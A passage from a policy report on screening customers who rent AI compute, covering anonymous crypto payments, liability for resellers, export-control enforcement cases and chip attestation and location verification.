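There is good evidence that illicit cryptocurrency business moves to new exchanges when old ones are shut down. The United States sanctioned Garantex, an exchange popular with Russian criminals, in April 2022. Garantex kept operating for almost three years, until US, German and Finnish authorities seized its website and servers in March 2025. Within months, the US Treasury sanctioned a successor, Grinex, which it said Garantex employees had created to keep the business going.

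The blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis estimated that ransomware payments fell from about $1.25 billion in 2023 to $814 million in 2024. It also observed that gangs were leaving more of their money in their own wallets, apparently because they were afraid to cash out. But police had broken up major gangs in the same period and more victims were refusing to pay, so it is unclear how much of the fall is due to checks at exchanges.

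I think these checks make illicit money slower and riskier to use, but not unusable. They would be less effective for compute. A gang needs an exchange to get dollars, but a renter who already holds cryptocurrency can spend it directly at any GPU marketplace that accepts self-held wallets. Exchange checks affect that renter only if the marketplace requires them.

### The case for anonymous access

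The people with the best reasons to avoid name-matched payments are often those whom identification would harm most. An exiled journalist, for example, might rent a GPU to run a private transcription model, so that no AI company sees the interview recordings. A payment record in the journalist's name undoes part of that protection, even if the provider never looks at the data. Sending the journalist to a regulated cryptocurrency exchange only moves the record to the exchange, and exchanges also leak data. In 2025 Coinbase disclosed that criminals had bribed support staff to obtain data on about 69,000 customers, including images of identity documents.

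Other people can't pay in the approved way. The World Bank counts about 1.3 billion adults without a financial account. Few of them want to rent an H100, but a larger group of likely renters has accounts that work badly across borders. Since Visa and Mastercard left Russia in 2022, cards issued there, including those held by the government's opponents, have not worked abroad. Runpod's *Manage Payment Card Declines* warns that card processors block international payments more readily, and Runpod recommends a Crypto.com account as a fallback, with any identity checks done in advance. A complete ban on cryptocurrency would remove that fallback even for researchers who are willing to identify themselves.

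For small customers, an identity check is a noticeable expense. Runpod accepts first deposits of $10, and Stripe has charged $1.50 to verify an identity document, which would be 15% of that deposit. Providers would also lose some sales, though there seem to be no public figures on the share of GPU rentals paid for in cryptocurrency. And they would lose a form of payment that customers can't reverse, which is valuable to a business that attracts people with stolen cards.

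A small anonymous allowance would avoid most of this harm. A provider could rent up to 8 chips to anyone without a name. However, someone could open 75 such accounts to get 600 chips, with no names to link them. The provider could therefore refuse fast connections between anonymous accounts, which would make the combined chips poor for training, and cap the total number of chips it rents anonymously. With a cap of 750 H100s, no one could cross the 12,000,000 TPP threshold anonymously at that provider, however many accounts they opened. Someone could still combine the allowances of several providers, and slow connections would do little to hinder running a finished model.

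## Making resellers answer for their customers

Identity checks, running totals and payment rules all depend on the provider dealing directly with whoever uses the chips. Resale puts another company between them, even when every document is genuine. Most resale is ordinary business. Resellers rent capacity in bulk, divide it up, and offer local billing or support that the large clouds don't. Liability rules would penalize resellers, and perhaps their suppliers, for serving the wrong users.

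### Where the user's name gets lost

A long resale chain might look like this:

chip owner → cloud → reseller → platform → user

The owner could be an investment company that bought the chips and leased them to the cloud. The cloud runs the data center and rents 2,000 chips to the reseller for a year. The reseller rents half of them to a platform, a website where users book chips by the hour or the month.

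| Link | What the supplier usually knows | What it usually doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Owner to cloud | The cloud's name and the data center's address | Whom the cloud serves |
| Cloud to reseller | The reseller's name, chips and hours | Whether one user or 200 share the chips |
| Reseller to platform | The platform's name and payment details | Who has accounts there |
| Platform to user | A login, a payment and the size of the job | Who is behind the account, unless it checks |

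The platform normally doesn't give the reseller the user's name. It has a commercial reason not to, because the reseller could then sell to the user directly. The size of the job is also lost at this point, so a user who books 400 chips on each of two platforms may hold 800 chips in one cloud without anyone at the cloud provider noticing.

Liability gives firms a reason to collect users' names and pass them on. This helps much more when the platform would otherwise have no name for the user than when the user is a front company, whose name doesn't identify who is behind it.

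### Four standards of liability, applied to one customer

Suppose a reseller outside the United States rents 1,000 H100s, about 15.8 million TPP, to Larch, an eight-month-old software company. Larch is a front for a Chinese group. The reseller's sales staff don't know this, but its support staff have answered several emails about Larch's chips that came from the group's email domain. The reseller has a written rule to ask every large customer about its parent company, but nobody asked Larch. The cloud provider that supplies the reseller has read the rule, inspected a sample of the reseller's files and found nothing wrong.

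| Standard | What the regulator has to prove | Reseller | Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing violation | Somebody at the firm knew who was behind Larch | Probably not liable | Not liable |
| Ignored warning signs | The firm had facts pointing to the group and didn't follow them up | Liable | Not liable |
| No reasonable procedures | The firm lacked proper checks or didn't apply them | Liable | Probably not liable |
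| Strict liability | A restricted company got the compute | Liable | Liable, if the rule extends to suppliers |

If resellers are liable only for knowing violations, they can avoid liability by not asking questions. Liability for ignoring warning signs makes that riskier, but a reseller that collects little information will have few signs to ignore. Under a standard that requires reasonable procedures, failing to check is itself a violation. The drawback is that firms may produce paperwork for its own sake, because a regulator can more easily tell whether a form is complete than whether anyone thought about the answers.

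Now suppose that Larch's staff had used only Larch's email addresses, and that the reseller had asked about the parent company and received a convincing lie. Only a strict liability rule would hold the reseller liable, and it probably wouldn't achieve much. The reseller has no obvious way to do better next time, so it will probably raise its prices or refuse customers who resemble Larch.

US export law already mixes these standards. If a destination always requires a license, a firm that ships a chip there without one can face a civil penalty whatever it knew, so an exporter could be liable for an honest mistake about a shipment to Malaysia. The November 2026 control on data centers that serve restricted companies depends on knowledge, so a data center operator in Norway that supplied Larch would be liable only if it knew, or had good reason to know, about the group.

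### "Failure to prevent" in UK law

The United Kingdom has the most developed version of the reasonable-procedures standard. Under the Bribery Act 2010, a company commits an offense if someone acting for it pays a bribe to win it business, even if no manager knew. The company has a defense if it proves it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. In 2017, Parliament created a similar offense for helping others evade tax, and it later created one for fraud, which came into force in September 2025. In each case the prosecution has to prove the underlying crime, but not that the company's directors knew about it or intended it.

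The bribery offense has led to some very large settlements. Rolls-Royce agreed in 2017 to pay about £497 million over bribery that had largely gone through intermediaries. The tax offense produced its first charge only in 2025, almost eight years after it took effect. Companies may have improved their procedures in the meantime, but the tax offense is a weak threat when prosecutors hardly use it.

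These offenses would need some redrafting to apply to compute, because they cover people who act for the company, such as employees and agents. A reseller might count as acting for the cloud provider, but Larch was the reseller's customer and did not act for it. A compute offense would have to cover failure to prevent a customer from getting restricted access, which is closer to banks' duties under money-laundering law.

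The fraud offense also exempts smaller firms. It applies only to organizations that meet at least two of three tests: more than 250 employees, more than £36 million in turnover and more than £18 million in assets. A reseller with 20 employees and no chips of its own could rent out £100 million worth of compute and still be exempt. A threshold based on the number of chips a firm rents out would suit compute better.

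### What US rules ask of resellers

#### The 2024 proposal

The January 2024 proposal used the reasonable-procedures approach. US resellers would have needed their own customer identification programs, and providers would have had to require them of their foreign resellers. If the Commerce Department asked to see a foreign reseller's program, the US provider would have had 10 business days to produce it. According to Slack and colleagues, a provider that learned a reseller had no program, or found evidence of malicious cyber activity, would have had to end the reseller's accounts and agreements within 30 days. Willful violations could have led to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine.

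The provider would have received the reseller's written program but not its customer list. A reseller with a good written program and careless staff could have kept operating for a long time.

#### Knowledge and indirect access in the November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security says the November rule applies to data centers that give restricted companies "direct or indirect" access to a significant volume of compute, and to compute supplied "to or for" such a company. An operator therefore can't avoid the rule by supplying a Chinese group through a reseller. The compute Larch rents also counts, because Larch rents it for the group.

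The knowledge test determines how far down the chain the operator has to look. Under that test, being aware that something is highly probable counts as knowing it. Morrison Foerster notes that the test applies at the time of the transaction, so an exporter that asked proper questions isn't liable merely because a front company is discovered later, though the operator may then need a license for the change in use.

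The cloud provider in the example knows nothing about Larch. The bureau requires data centers to perform due diligence on "their customers", and Larch is the reseller's customer. But asking the reseller nothing could look like willful avoidance, especially if the reseller rents 5,000 chips and advertises in Chinese. A cautious operator will want a written assurance from each reseller about its customers' ultimate parents and the total compute that restricted companies receive.

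The rule is less clear about a reseller that owns no chips. Such a firm neither owns nor operates the data center, and it arguably transfers nothing by reselling access, so it may not need a license. Other export provisions forbid anyone to cause or assist a violation, and these would cover a reseller that knew about Larch. A reseller that was merely careless may escape both the license requirement and these provisions, a gap the bureau could close when it revises the rule.

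The rule does cover chips built into a foreign server. Foreign-made products with only a little American content are often exempt from US export rules, but Morrison Foerster explains that firms can't use this exemption when there is knowledge of a prohibited use at any point in the supply chain.

Some resellers may also face questions about old contracts, despite the bureau's earlier position on cloud computing. In Morrison Foerster's view, the November rule includes contestable statements about whether earlier deployments were legal.

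#### Screening by the buyer under the January 2026 rule

The January 2026 rule on chips such as Nvidia's H200 comes closer to tracing names to the end of the chain. It allows case-by-case review, instead of a presumption of denial, for exports of these chips to China and Macau. In return, the exporter has to vouch for how the consignee, the company receiving the chips, will control remote access. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires three things of the exporter here:

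1. It obtains a description of the consignee's know-your-customer procedures and sends it to the bureau.
2. It lists the intended remote users that are in China, Macau, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba, Belarus or Venezuela, or whose headquarters or ultimate parent's headquarters are there.
3. If the consignee rents out compute, the exporter verifies that prohibited parties, such as military users and companies on the Entity List, will get no access to the chips or to algorithms trained on them. It also verifies that the weights of such models (the numbers that make up a trained model) won't go to users whom the application didn't disclose, unless the bureau agrees.

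The government thus sees users' names before the chips leave the United States, which neither the 2024 proposal nor a resale contract would achieve. But the list includes only the users the consignee plans to serve at the time the exporter applies, and the exporter knows little about them beyond what the consignee tells it. US officials also need the Chinese government's cooperation to inspect sites in China. The exporter can put pressure on the consignee mainly by refusing to sell it more chips.

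The bureau expects this rule to add 100 license applications a year and 28.3 hours of paperwork in total, or about 17 minutes per application. That may be enough time to fill in a form, but it can't include finding out who the remote users are.

### What contracts can do without a new law

A cloud provider can already write many of these duties into its contracts. A flow-down clause requires the reseller to put the provider's screening terms into its own contracts, and its customers to do the same in theirs. Since March 2024, the EU has required exporters to include a similar clause, banning re-export to Russia, in many of their foreign sales contracts. Enforcement is the weak point, because the provider has a contract only with the reseller. If a platform that buys from the reseller breaks the terms, the reseller has to act against its own paying customer.

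An audit right lets the cloud provider inspect the reseller's records. Resellers will resist this if the provider also sells to users directly. An independent auditor could solve this problem by telling the provider only whether the records are complete and whether any user exceeds a threshold.

The simplest clause bans sub-letting. A cloud that allows only one resale would have just one extra firm to supervise for each user. But platforms would then have to rent directly from the clouds or close, and sub-letting can be hard to define. A company that sells access to its own chatbot on rented chips is clearly selling a service, but if it lets customers upload their own training programs, it is effectively renting out compute.

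A termination clause should take effect quickly and cut off as few innocent customers as possible. In the 30 days the 2024 proposal allowed, Larch could finish a third of a 90-day training run. But ending the whole contract overnight would cut off the reseller's other customers too. The cloud provider could instead require the reseller to suspend a suspect user within two days, and drop the reseller only if it refuses or the problem recurs.

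Written statements about who will use the chips are useful even when nobody can verify them at the time, because a false one may be fraud under local law.

### Megaspeed and other enforcement cases

Singapore has used fraud law in this way. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) states that the government doesn't enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. But between February 2025 and July 2026, the government charged four people and four companies. The charges, which are unproven, include fraud by false representation in the purchase of servers and carry up to 20 years in prison.

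Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, is the best-known case in the region, though most of the public record is suspicion. *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (Evertiq, 2026) cites earlier reporting that the company bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips over two years. The US Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the next month. The Justice Department has since taken the lead in a criminal investigation.

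On November 23, 2026, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List. US authorities allege that Megaspeed diverted advanced chips to China, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026), but the listing itself cites only a "significant risk" of diversion, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). One of the seven companies is reportedly a subsidiary of Alibaba, which denies that it diverted restricted chips. Megaspeed faces no reported criminal charges. It says that it takes its export obligations "extremely seriously" and has hired an American law firm to count its GPUs.

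Singapore's police have been investigating Megaspeed since February 2025 over possible false declarations about servers that went through Singapore to Malaysia. They want to know whether the servers then went somewhere else. In February 2026 they concluded that there was not enough evidence that the company's former chief executive had committed an offense over the declarations. But they assessed that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information about her role, so they warned her and barred her from returning. They are still investigating the company and six other people. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs complains that it received limited information from the American server maker Supermicro, despite asking US authorities for help.

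Timing matters most for reseller liability. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed 17 months before the US blacklisted it. Liang (2026), in *Megaspeed on US blacklist*, reports that US officials will probably refuse licenses to deal with the listed firms. This severe sanction came more than two years after investigators first became suspicious. This suggests that questioning a supplier early can interrupt sales much faster than a penalty can.

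A US indictment from March 2026 describes a different failure. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers from an American manufacturer and posed as the end user, while many of the servers went on to China. Prosecutors allege that one of the manufacturer's co-founders took part and that the group showed inspectors non-working replicas of the servers. The department stresses that these are accusations. If they are true, a senior colleague was working against the manufacturer's compliance staff along with a dishonest customer, and more paperwork from the customer would hardly have helped them.

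Evertiq reports that, by the government's count in November 2026, six investigations had led to charges against 17 people over alleged chip smuggling. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports another case, in which a Chinese national was charged over 917 servers. Nearly all of these cases concern the resale of hardware, which leaves shipping records. There seems to be no public case yet of a regulator penalizing a reseller for renting compute to the wrong customer.

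Two finished cases from neighboring industries involve admissions or agreed penalties. In July 2025 the chip-design software company Cadence agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million over sales of about $45 million to a Chinese military university on the Entity List. The university had ordered under another name, and employees of Cadence's Chinese subsidiary knew this. In February 2026 Applied Materials, which makes chip-manufacturing equipment, agreed to pay about $252 million over exports worth about $126 million.

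### When a penalty deters

Suppose a reseller can earn a 20% margin on a $50 million contract with a customer it knows it should refuse. The deal is worth $10 million to the reseller. A penalty deters it if

chance of detection × penalty > $10 million

The main US export-control statute allows a civil penalty per violation of $374,474 (as adjusted for inflation in January 2025) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. A willful violation is also a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

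| Penalty | Amount | Detection rate needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sum, one violation | $0.37 million | None is high enough |
| Fixed sum, 12 monthly violations | $4.5 million | None is high enough |
| Twice the contract | $100 million | 10% |
| Twice the contract, settled for half | $50 million | 20% |
| Twice the contract, but the reseller has only $5 million | $5 million | None is high enough |

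For penalties based on the contract's value, the size of the contract cancels out:

detection rate needed = profit margin ÷ penalty multiple = 20% ÷ 2 = 10%

A restricted customer may well pay extra for a supplier willing to ignore the restrictions. If that raises the margin to 40%, the necessary detection rate is 20%. Delay also weakens the penalty. At an interest rate of 10%, a $100 million penalty three years from now is worth about $75 million today, so regulators would have to detect 13% of such deals.

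The "value of the transaction" is also uncertain for rented compute. If the violation is an unlicensed transfer of chips, a regulator might use the price of the chips. At $2.50 per chip-hour, $50 million rents about 2,280 H100s for a year. If each costs $30,000, they are worth about $68 million, and the maximum penalty would be about $137 million.

The liability standard also affects whether penalties deter resellers, because regulators have to prove a violation after they detect it. Suppose they detect 20% of these deals. If they can prove that the reseller knew in only a third of those cases, its risk of a penalty is about 7%, which is too low to deter it. If they can prove that its procedures were inadequate in two-thirds, the risk is 13%, which is enough. The real detection rate is unknown because charges cover only the schemes that were caught, though test purchases could provide a better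 estimate for simple violations.

The problem in the last row of the table is probably the most serious. A reseller needs only an office, some staff and a contract with a cloud provider, and it can be nearly worthless by the time a regulator fines it. UK prosecutors faced this problem in 2018, when a jury convicted Skansen Interiors, a small refurbishment company, of failing to prevent bribery. The company no longer did any business and had no assets, so the judge imposed no penalty.

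A regulator could make large resellers post a bond, as US customs does with importers. Such bonds commonly cost a financially sound business 1% to 3% of their value each year. A reseller with $5 million would need a $95 million bond to cover the full penalty, which would cost roughly $1 million to $2.9 million a year. That would take up to 29% of its profit on the contract, and an insurer would probably charge a new firm more. It would be cheaper to make the cloud provider pay whatever its reseller can't. Large cloud providers have the money and would then choose their resellers more carefully.

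Ordinary insurance is less suitable. Policies commonly exclude fines for deliberate violations, and some countries don't allow firms to insure against penalties at all. No premiums for this particular risk appear to be public. A rough estimate for an honest reseller under strict liability is possible. If one large customer in 500 is an undetectable front company, and regulators later discover 20% of those, the expected penalty per $50 million contract is

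1/500 × 20% × $100 million = $40,000

This is only 0.08% of the contract, but the reseller would face either no penalty or one that could bankrupt it.

### Refused regions, small resellers and foreign firms

Resellers that can't tell good customers from bad ones could refuse every start-up in Malaysia or Thailand to avoid another customer like Larch. Large banks have reacted to a similar risk. They hold accounts for smaller foreign banks so that these can make international payments, and the number of such relationships fell by about a fifth between 2011 and 2018. This was partly because profits were low and partly because the large banks feared penalties for what the foreign banks' customers did.

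A reasonable-procedures defense reduces this danger because, unlike strict liability, it protects a reseller that serves such a start-up after a proper check. The defense has to be specific, though. Bank regulators told banks to judge customers individually, but many banks still found it easier to stop serving whole groups of them. A published list of steps that suffice for an order of 600 chips would give resellers more confidence than a general promise of fairness.

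Small resellers have a different complaint, which is that compliance would take a larger share of their profit. One compliance employee at $150,000 a year would take 1.5% of a $10 million profit. A reseller with $2 million in sales and the same 20% margin earns $400,000, so the same employee would take more than a third. Some small resellers would close, leaving customers with fewer and larger suppliers. Regulators could limit the duties to large orders, or let several resellers share a verification service that also keeps their customer lists from the cloud provider. Neither measure would save a small reseller that depends on one very large customer, but this is also the kind of reseller that would be most useful to an evader.

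The objection about foreign firms is the hardest to answer, because the United States can't easily fine a reseller with no American assets or staff. It can still put pressure on the reseller through the companies that supply it. A cloud provider can end a contract, Nvidia can refuse to sell, and the government can cut off American technology without a trial by adding the reseller to the Entity List. For an established reseller, losing access to Nvidia chips may well be worse than any fine. A company set up for a single deal won't be deterred, so suppliers need to check new resellers with extra care before the first large order. The threat also weakens as Chinese chips improve, since a reseller that can do without American hardware has much less to lose.

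## Tying chip attestation and location checks to a verified customer

Contracts and penalties depend on what companies say about who is using a chip. The chip can provide evidence that doesn't depend on a reseller's word, but only about itself. A location check shows where the chip is, and attestation shows which chip it is and what software it runs. Neither shows who is using it over the internet. An H100 in a permitted data center in Kuala Lumpur produces the same results whether its user is a Malaysian hospital or Larch, the front company that rented 1,000 chips for a Chinese group.

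Most proposals for these techniques address smuggling, where a regulator mainly wants to know the chip's location. Customer screening also requires a record of who is renting the chip.

### How a chip proves its identity

Attestation relies on digital signatures, which only someone with the secret key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can check.

1. The manufacturer gives each chip its own secret device key, which should never leave the chip.
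2. The manufacturer signs a certificate stating that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip with a particular identity.
3. The verifier, meaning whoever wants to check the chip, sends it a challenge, which is a random number that nobody has used before.
4. The chip computes a short code from its firmware (the built-in software that runs it) and its security settings. This code is called a measurement. The chip signs the measurement and the challenge together.
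5. The verifier checks the certificate, the signature and the challenge, and compares the measurement with the manufacturer's published value for approved firmware.

The certificate stops an operator from reporting a chip that doesn't exist, and the challenge stops it from reusing an old response. If someone has altered the firmware, its measurement won't match the expected value.

Nvidia's recent data center chips already support attestation. According to Nvidia, a small program on the server sends data to the company's monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, and an attestation service compares the chips' measurements with reference values.

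Attestation would have been useful in the March 2026 server case, in which prosecutors allege that the group showed inspectors non-working replicas. A replica has no device key, so it can't sign a challenge. But a valid signature is little evidence of what the customer is running, because it normally covers only the chip's own firmware, and a chip with approved firmware can run any training program. Attesting the customer's program as well requires the server's main processor to measure it, which some confidential computing services support.

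### What a 4-millisecond reply proves

The usual proposal for locating these chips is to have a landmark server, a trusted computer at a known place, send each chip a signal and time the reply. GPS is a poor alternative. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that satellite signals often can't get through data center walls and that operators could fake them.

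Light in optical fiber covers about 200 km per millisecond, and the signal has to go there and back:

maximum distance = round-trip time × 200 km per millisecond ÷ 2

A reply after 4 milliseconds therefore means that the chip is at most about 400 km away. It is usually much closer, because cables take detours and network equipment adds delay. An operator can delay the reply, which makes the chip look farther away, but can't make it arrive sooner than physics allows, so a chip in China can't appear to be near a server in Kuala Lumpur.

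The Chinese island of Hainan is about 1,900 km from Kuala Lumpur, so a reply from there takes at least 19 milliseconds by fiber. Radio links are faster, at close to 300 km per millisecond, and a cautious verifier would assume that speed. The 4-millisecond reply could then have come from up to 600 km away, but a reply from Hainan would still take at least about 12.7 milliseconds, so Hainan is ruled out either way.

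A slow reply is much harder to interpret. A 30-millisecond reply could come from a chip in China or from one in Kuala Lumpur behind a congested network. The verifier can repeat the measurement and keep the fastest result, because network delays can only make a reply slower. It can also use several landmarks. If the same chip answers a landmark in Kuala Lumpur within 4 milliseconds and one in Singapore within 2, it must be within 400 km of the first and 200 km of the second, which leaves southern Malaysia, Singapore and part of Indonesia.

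Researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, put location accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but may not be enough to tell Singapore from the Malaysian data centers just across the strait.

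A quick reply doesn't show where a chip is without attestation, because any computer in Kuala Lumpur could send it. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a design in which the chip answers the landmark with its authenticated identity. Signing the answer takes time, and each extra millisecond adds 100 km to the chip's maximum possible distance from the landmark. The chip and the landmark can avoid most of this delay by agreeing beforehand on a temporary key for the reply.

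The scheme depends on the device key staying secret. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip may be able to extract its key, after which another machine could answer in its place. A dishonest landmark operator could also report false times. A chip that is switched off or disconnected doesn't answer, so somebody has to decide how long a chip may go without responding before it counts as missing.

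### Joining the chip, the session and the customer

A provider's allocation software records which account is using which chips, but a regulator would have to trust the provider to report this accurately. To improve on this, each party could sign the part of the record that it knows first-hand.

| Part | Contents | Who signs |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | Identity and firmware measurement | The chip, with a key the manufacturer has certified |
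| Place | Reply times and the date | The landmark operator |
| Customer | A code for a verified company, and the date of the check | Whoever did the KYC check |
| Session | The chips, the start and end times, and the customer's code | The provider and the customer |

A session here is one customer's continuous use of particular chips. The four parts could fit together as follows:

1. After a successful KYC check, the checker issues the customer a digital credential, which contains the code and a public key. The customer keeps the matching secret key.
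2. When the customer starts a job, the provider writes the session record, and both sign it.
3. An independent verifier computes its challenge to each chip from the session record and a new random number.
4. The chip signs its measurement and the challenge, which ties its answer to that session.
5. The verifier repeats this every hour until the provider and the customer sign the end time.

Any change to the session record would change the challenge, so the provider can't swap in another customer's code afterwards without leaving a mismatch. It also can't list chips it doesn't have. Such records would help an operator far more than its bills do in working out whether customers from restricted countries together hold more than 12,000,000 TPP.

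These checks still depend on the provider being trustworthy. The chip signs whatever challenge it receives and can't verify that the customer's code belongs to the person using the chip. A provider could open a session for a cooperative company and give the login to someone else. It could also run the chips without opening a session and report them as idle.

The customer's signature gives some protection against the first lie, since a provider can't sign for a hospital that knows nothing about the job, but it gives none if the company named in the record is complicit. An auditor is more likely to catch the second lie. At full load, 600 H100s draw about 420 kilowatts, several times what they draw when idle, so the electricity bill would contradict the provider's report. Regulators could also have an outside firm do the KYC check and issue the credential, so that a dishonest provider couldn't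 invent customers.

Nvidia now requires neoclouds, the cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips, to list their customers and each customer's capacity needs before it allocates chips, according to Faisal (2026). The article, *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, relays a report in The Information. Nvidia declined to comment. If the report is right, Nvidia already collects some of the necessary information and can compare a neocloud's expected customers with the number of chips it wants. The session record is still needed to show which customer uses which chip after delivery, because the list is drawn up beforehand.

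### A moved chip, a front company and a shared chip

| Case | Location check | Attestation | Joined record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 chips leave Malaysia for China | Slow replies or silence | Makes it harder for other chips to answer for them | Shows who last rented them |
| Larch rents chips in a permitted data center | Passes | Passes | Names Larch but not the group behind it |
| Seven customers share each chip | Passes | Passes | Works if it records each customer's share |

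#### The moved chips

After the move, the 600 chips either respond too slowly to the landmark server in Kuala Lumpur or stop responding. One chip going offline is weak evidence, because chips break and operators switch them off. If 2% of 100,000 monitored chips are offline at any time for ordinary reasons, that is 2,000 chips. But if 600 chips at one site stop responding in the same week, the site is worth a visit.

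Buyers who smuggle chips may start renting compute instead. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) describes remote access through the cloud as the path of least resistance, and location checks don't prevent it. If location checks work well, they will probably send more restricted customers to compute providers, which makes KYC checks more important.

#### The front company

Larch passes every test because the chips are where they should be, the firmware is genuine, and Larch, as a real company, has a valid credential. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* makes the same point, noting that a GPU in Singapore could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. This seems right as an objection to relying on location alone.

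Once somebody found out about Larch, the joined record would still show investigators which chips it had used and for how long, and would let them look for its credential at other providers. Any other front companies the group had would still look unrelated.

#### The shared chip

Operators can divide an H100 into as many as seven isolated parts and rent each to a different customer, but the chip has only one device key. If 840 H100s were each divided equally among the same seven customers, a record that lists whole chips would count 840 for each customer, or about 13.3 million TPP. Each customer would actually have 120 chips' worth, or about 1.9 million TPP. If one of the customers were Chinese, this overcount would lead the operator to apply for a license it didn't need.

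The opposite mistake is a record with room for only one customer per chip, which is worse for screening because it leaves out the other six. So each session's entry has to include the customer's share of the chip as well as the times, and the shares can't add up to more than one. Large training runs normally use whole chips, so this is mostly a problem for small customers and for running finished models. Resellers raise a similar problem, because the record names the reseller instead of its customers unless they also have credentials.

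### How ready the technology is, and what it costs

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, did much to draw attention to location checks. Its *Location Verification for AI Chips*, by Asher Brass and Onni Aarne, compared several methods in 2024 and found timed replies the most promising, because operators would struggle to fake them and manufacturers could add them through software. IAPS estimated that the system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years, and suggested pairing it with a chip registry.

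That is very cheap, at most $2 per chip when spread over 500,000 chips that sell for around $30,000 each. But somebody also has to follow up the alarms. If those chips were at 500 sites, and one site in 20 needed a $20,000 visit each year, the visits would cost $500,000 a year. They could easily become the larger expense.

In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an interview with Tavenner (2026), Jacob Feldgoise of CSET said that he and two colleagues had assessed five ways to check where chips are: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation (which includes GPS and timed replies). They asked whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and timed replies met all four criteria.

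They then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed replies. This is good evidence for trying timed replies first, but weaker evidence about how much smuggling either method would stop. Feldgoise called the deterrent effect "unknowable". He recommended inspections as a supplement, especially for following up suspicious results.

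*Secure, Governable Chips* (Aarne, Fist and Withers, 2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, examined the broader idea of "on-chip governance". The term refers to secure mechanisms in chips or related hardware that could enforce policy, with new rules arriving as software updates. The report found that leading chips already had many of the necessary features but needed hardening before anyone could trust them in hostile hands. It suggested that manufacturers begin with firmware updates, then make chips that show signs of tampering, and later try to make tampering impractical. It also called for a government working group led by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and for commercial incentives to build more secure chips.

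*Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (Kulp and colleagues, 2024), a working paper from the research organization RAND, proposed two mechanisms that restrict what chips can do instead of reporting where they are. One requires a chip to have a renewable license to keep working, similar to government tokens. The other, called a fixed set, lets a chip communicate at high speed only with a preset group of other chips. A buyer could then own several small groups but couldn't connect them into one large cluster. This would help against customers who split up their purchases, but it must be built into the hardware, so it would mostly affect future chips.

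The term "hardware-enabled mechanisms" covers many technologies at very different stages of development. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* focuses on methods that governments could introduce within about a year. Timed replies are among the nearer-term technologies. Tamper-proof chips are the furthest from being ready, and there seems to be no reliable public figure for their cost.

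The joined record would need no new chip, but providers would have to change their software. Three programmers working for six months, at $200,000 a year each, would cost $300,000, or just under 2% of what a single customer with 760 H100s pays in a year. A provider with 20,000 chips that attest every hour would also collect about 175 million signed statements a year. At 5 kilobytes each, they would take up about 876 gigabytes, which costs a few hundred dollars a year to store.

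A small marketplace would have more trouble because it doesn't control the machines, and many of their owners rent out older or consumer chips with weaker attestation or none. A regulator could require the record only for large blocks of recent chips, which small marketplaces rarely offer.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

In December 2025, Nvidia announced an optional service that would let data center operators monitor the condition of their chips. The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* reported that the software could also estimate a chip's location from the delay in reaching Nvidia's servers. An Nvidia official made the modest claim that its accuracy was comparable to that of other internet-based services. The Decoder expected the location feature to come first to Blackwell, the generation after the H100 and H200.

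On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use the tool, by then called Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia has not said when the requirement will start. The tool is free, and Nvidia says it already monitors more than 100,000 GPUs (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Nvidia will also keep visiting customers' sites after delivery. In Southeast Asia, cloud providers reportedly have to join a monitoring program to become official Nvidia partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

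The requirement improves on voluntary adoption because the operators most likely to hide something would never have opted in. Nvidia can also enforce it without a court by refusing to sell more chips. But it covers only neoclouds, and a smuggler can pose as another kind of company. The tool's scale is also still limited. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, over four times as many as the tool monitors.

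Location checks have had few public tests. Transformer reports a successful demonstration on H100s, and Nvidia showed its version privately before releasing it. The 100,000 monitored GPUs are much better evidence that the software runs at scale. None of this shows how well the software would work against an operator with the chips in its own building and a strong reason to cheat. Until November, those operators could decline to install it, so the new requirement may provide the first serious test.

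### The Chip Security Act

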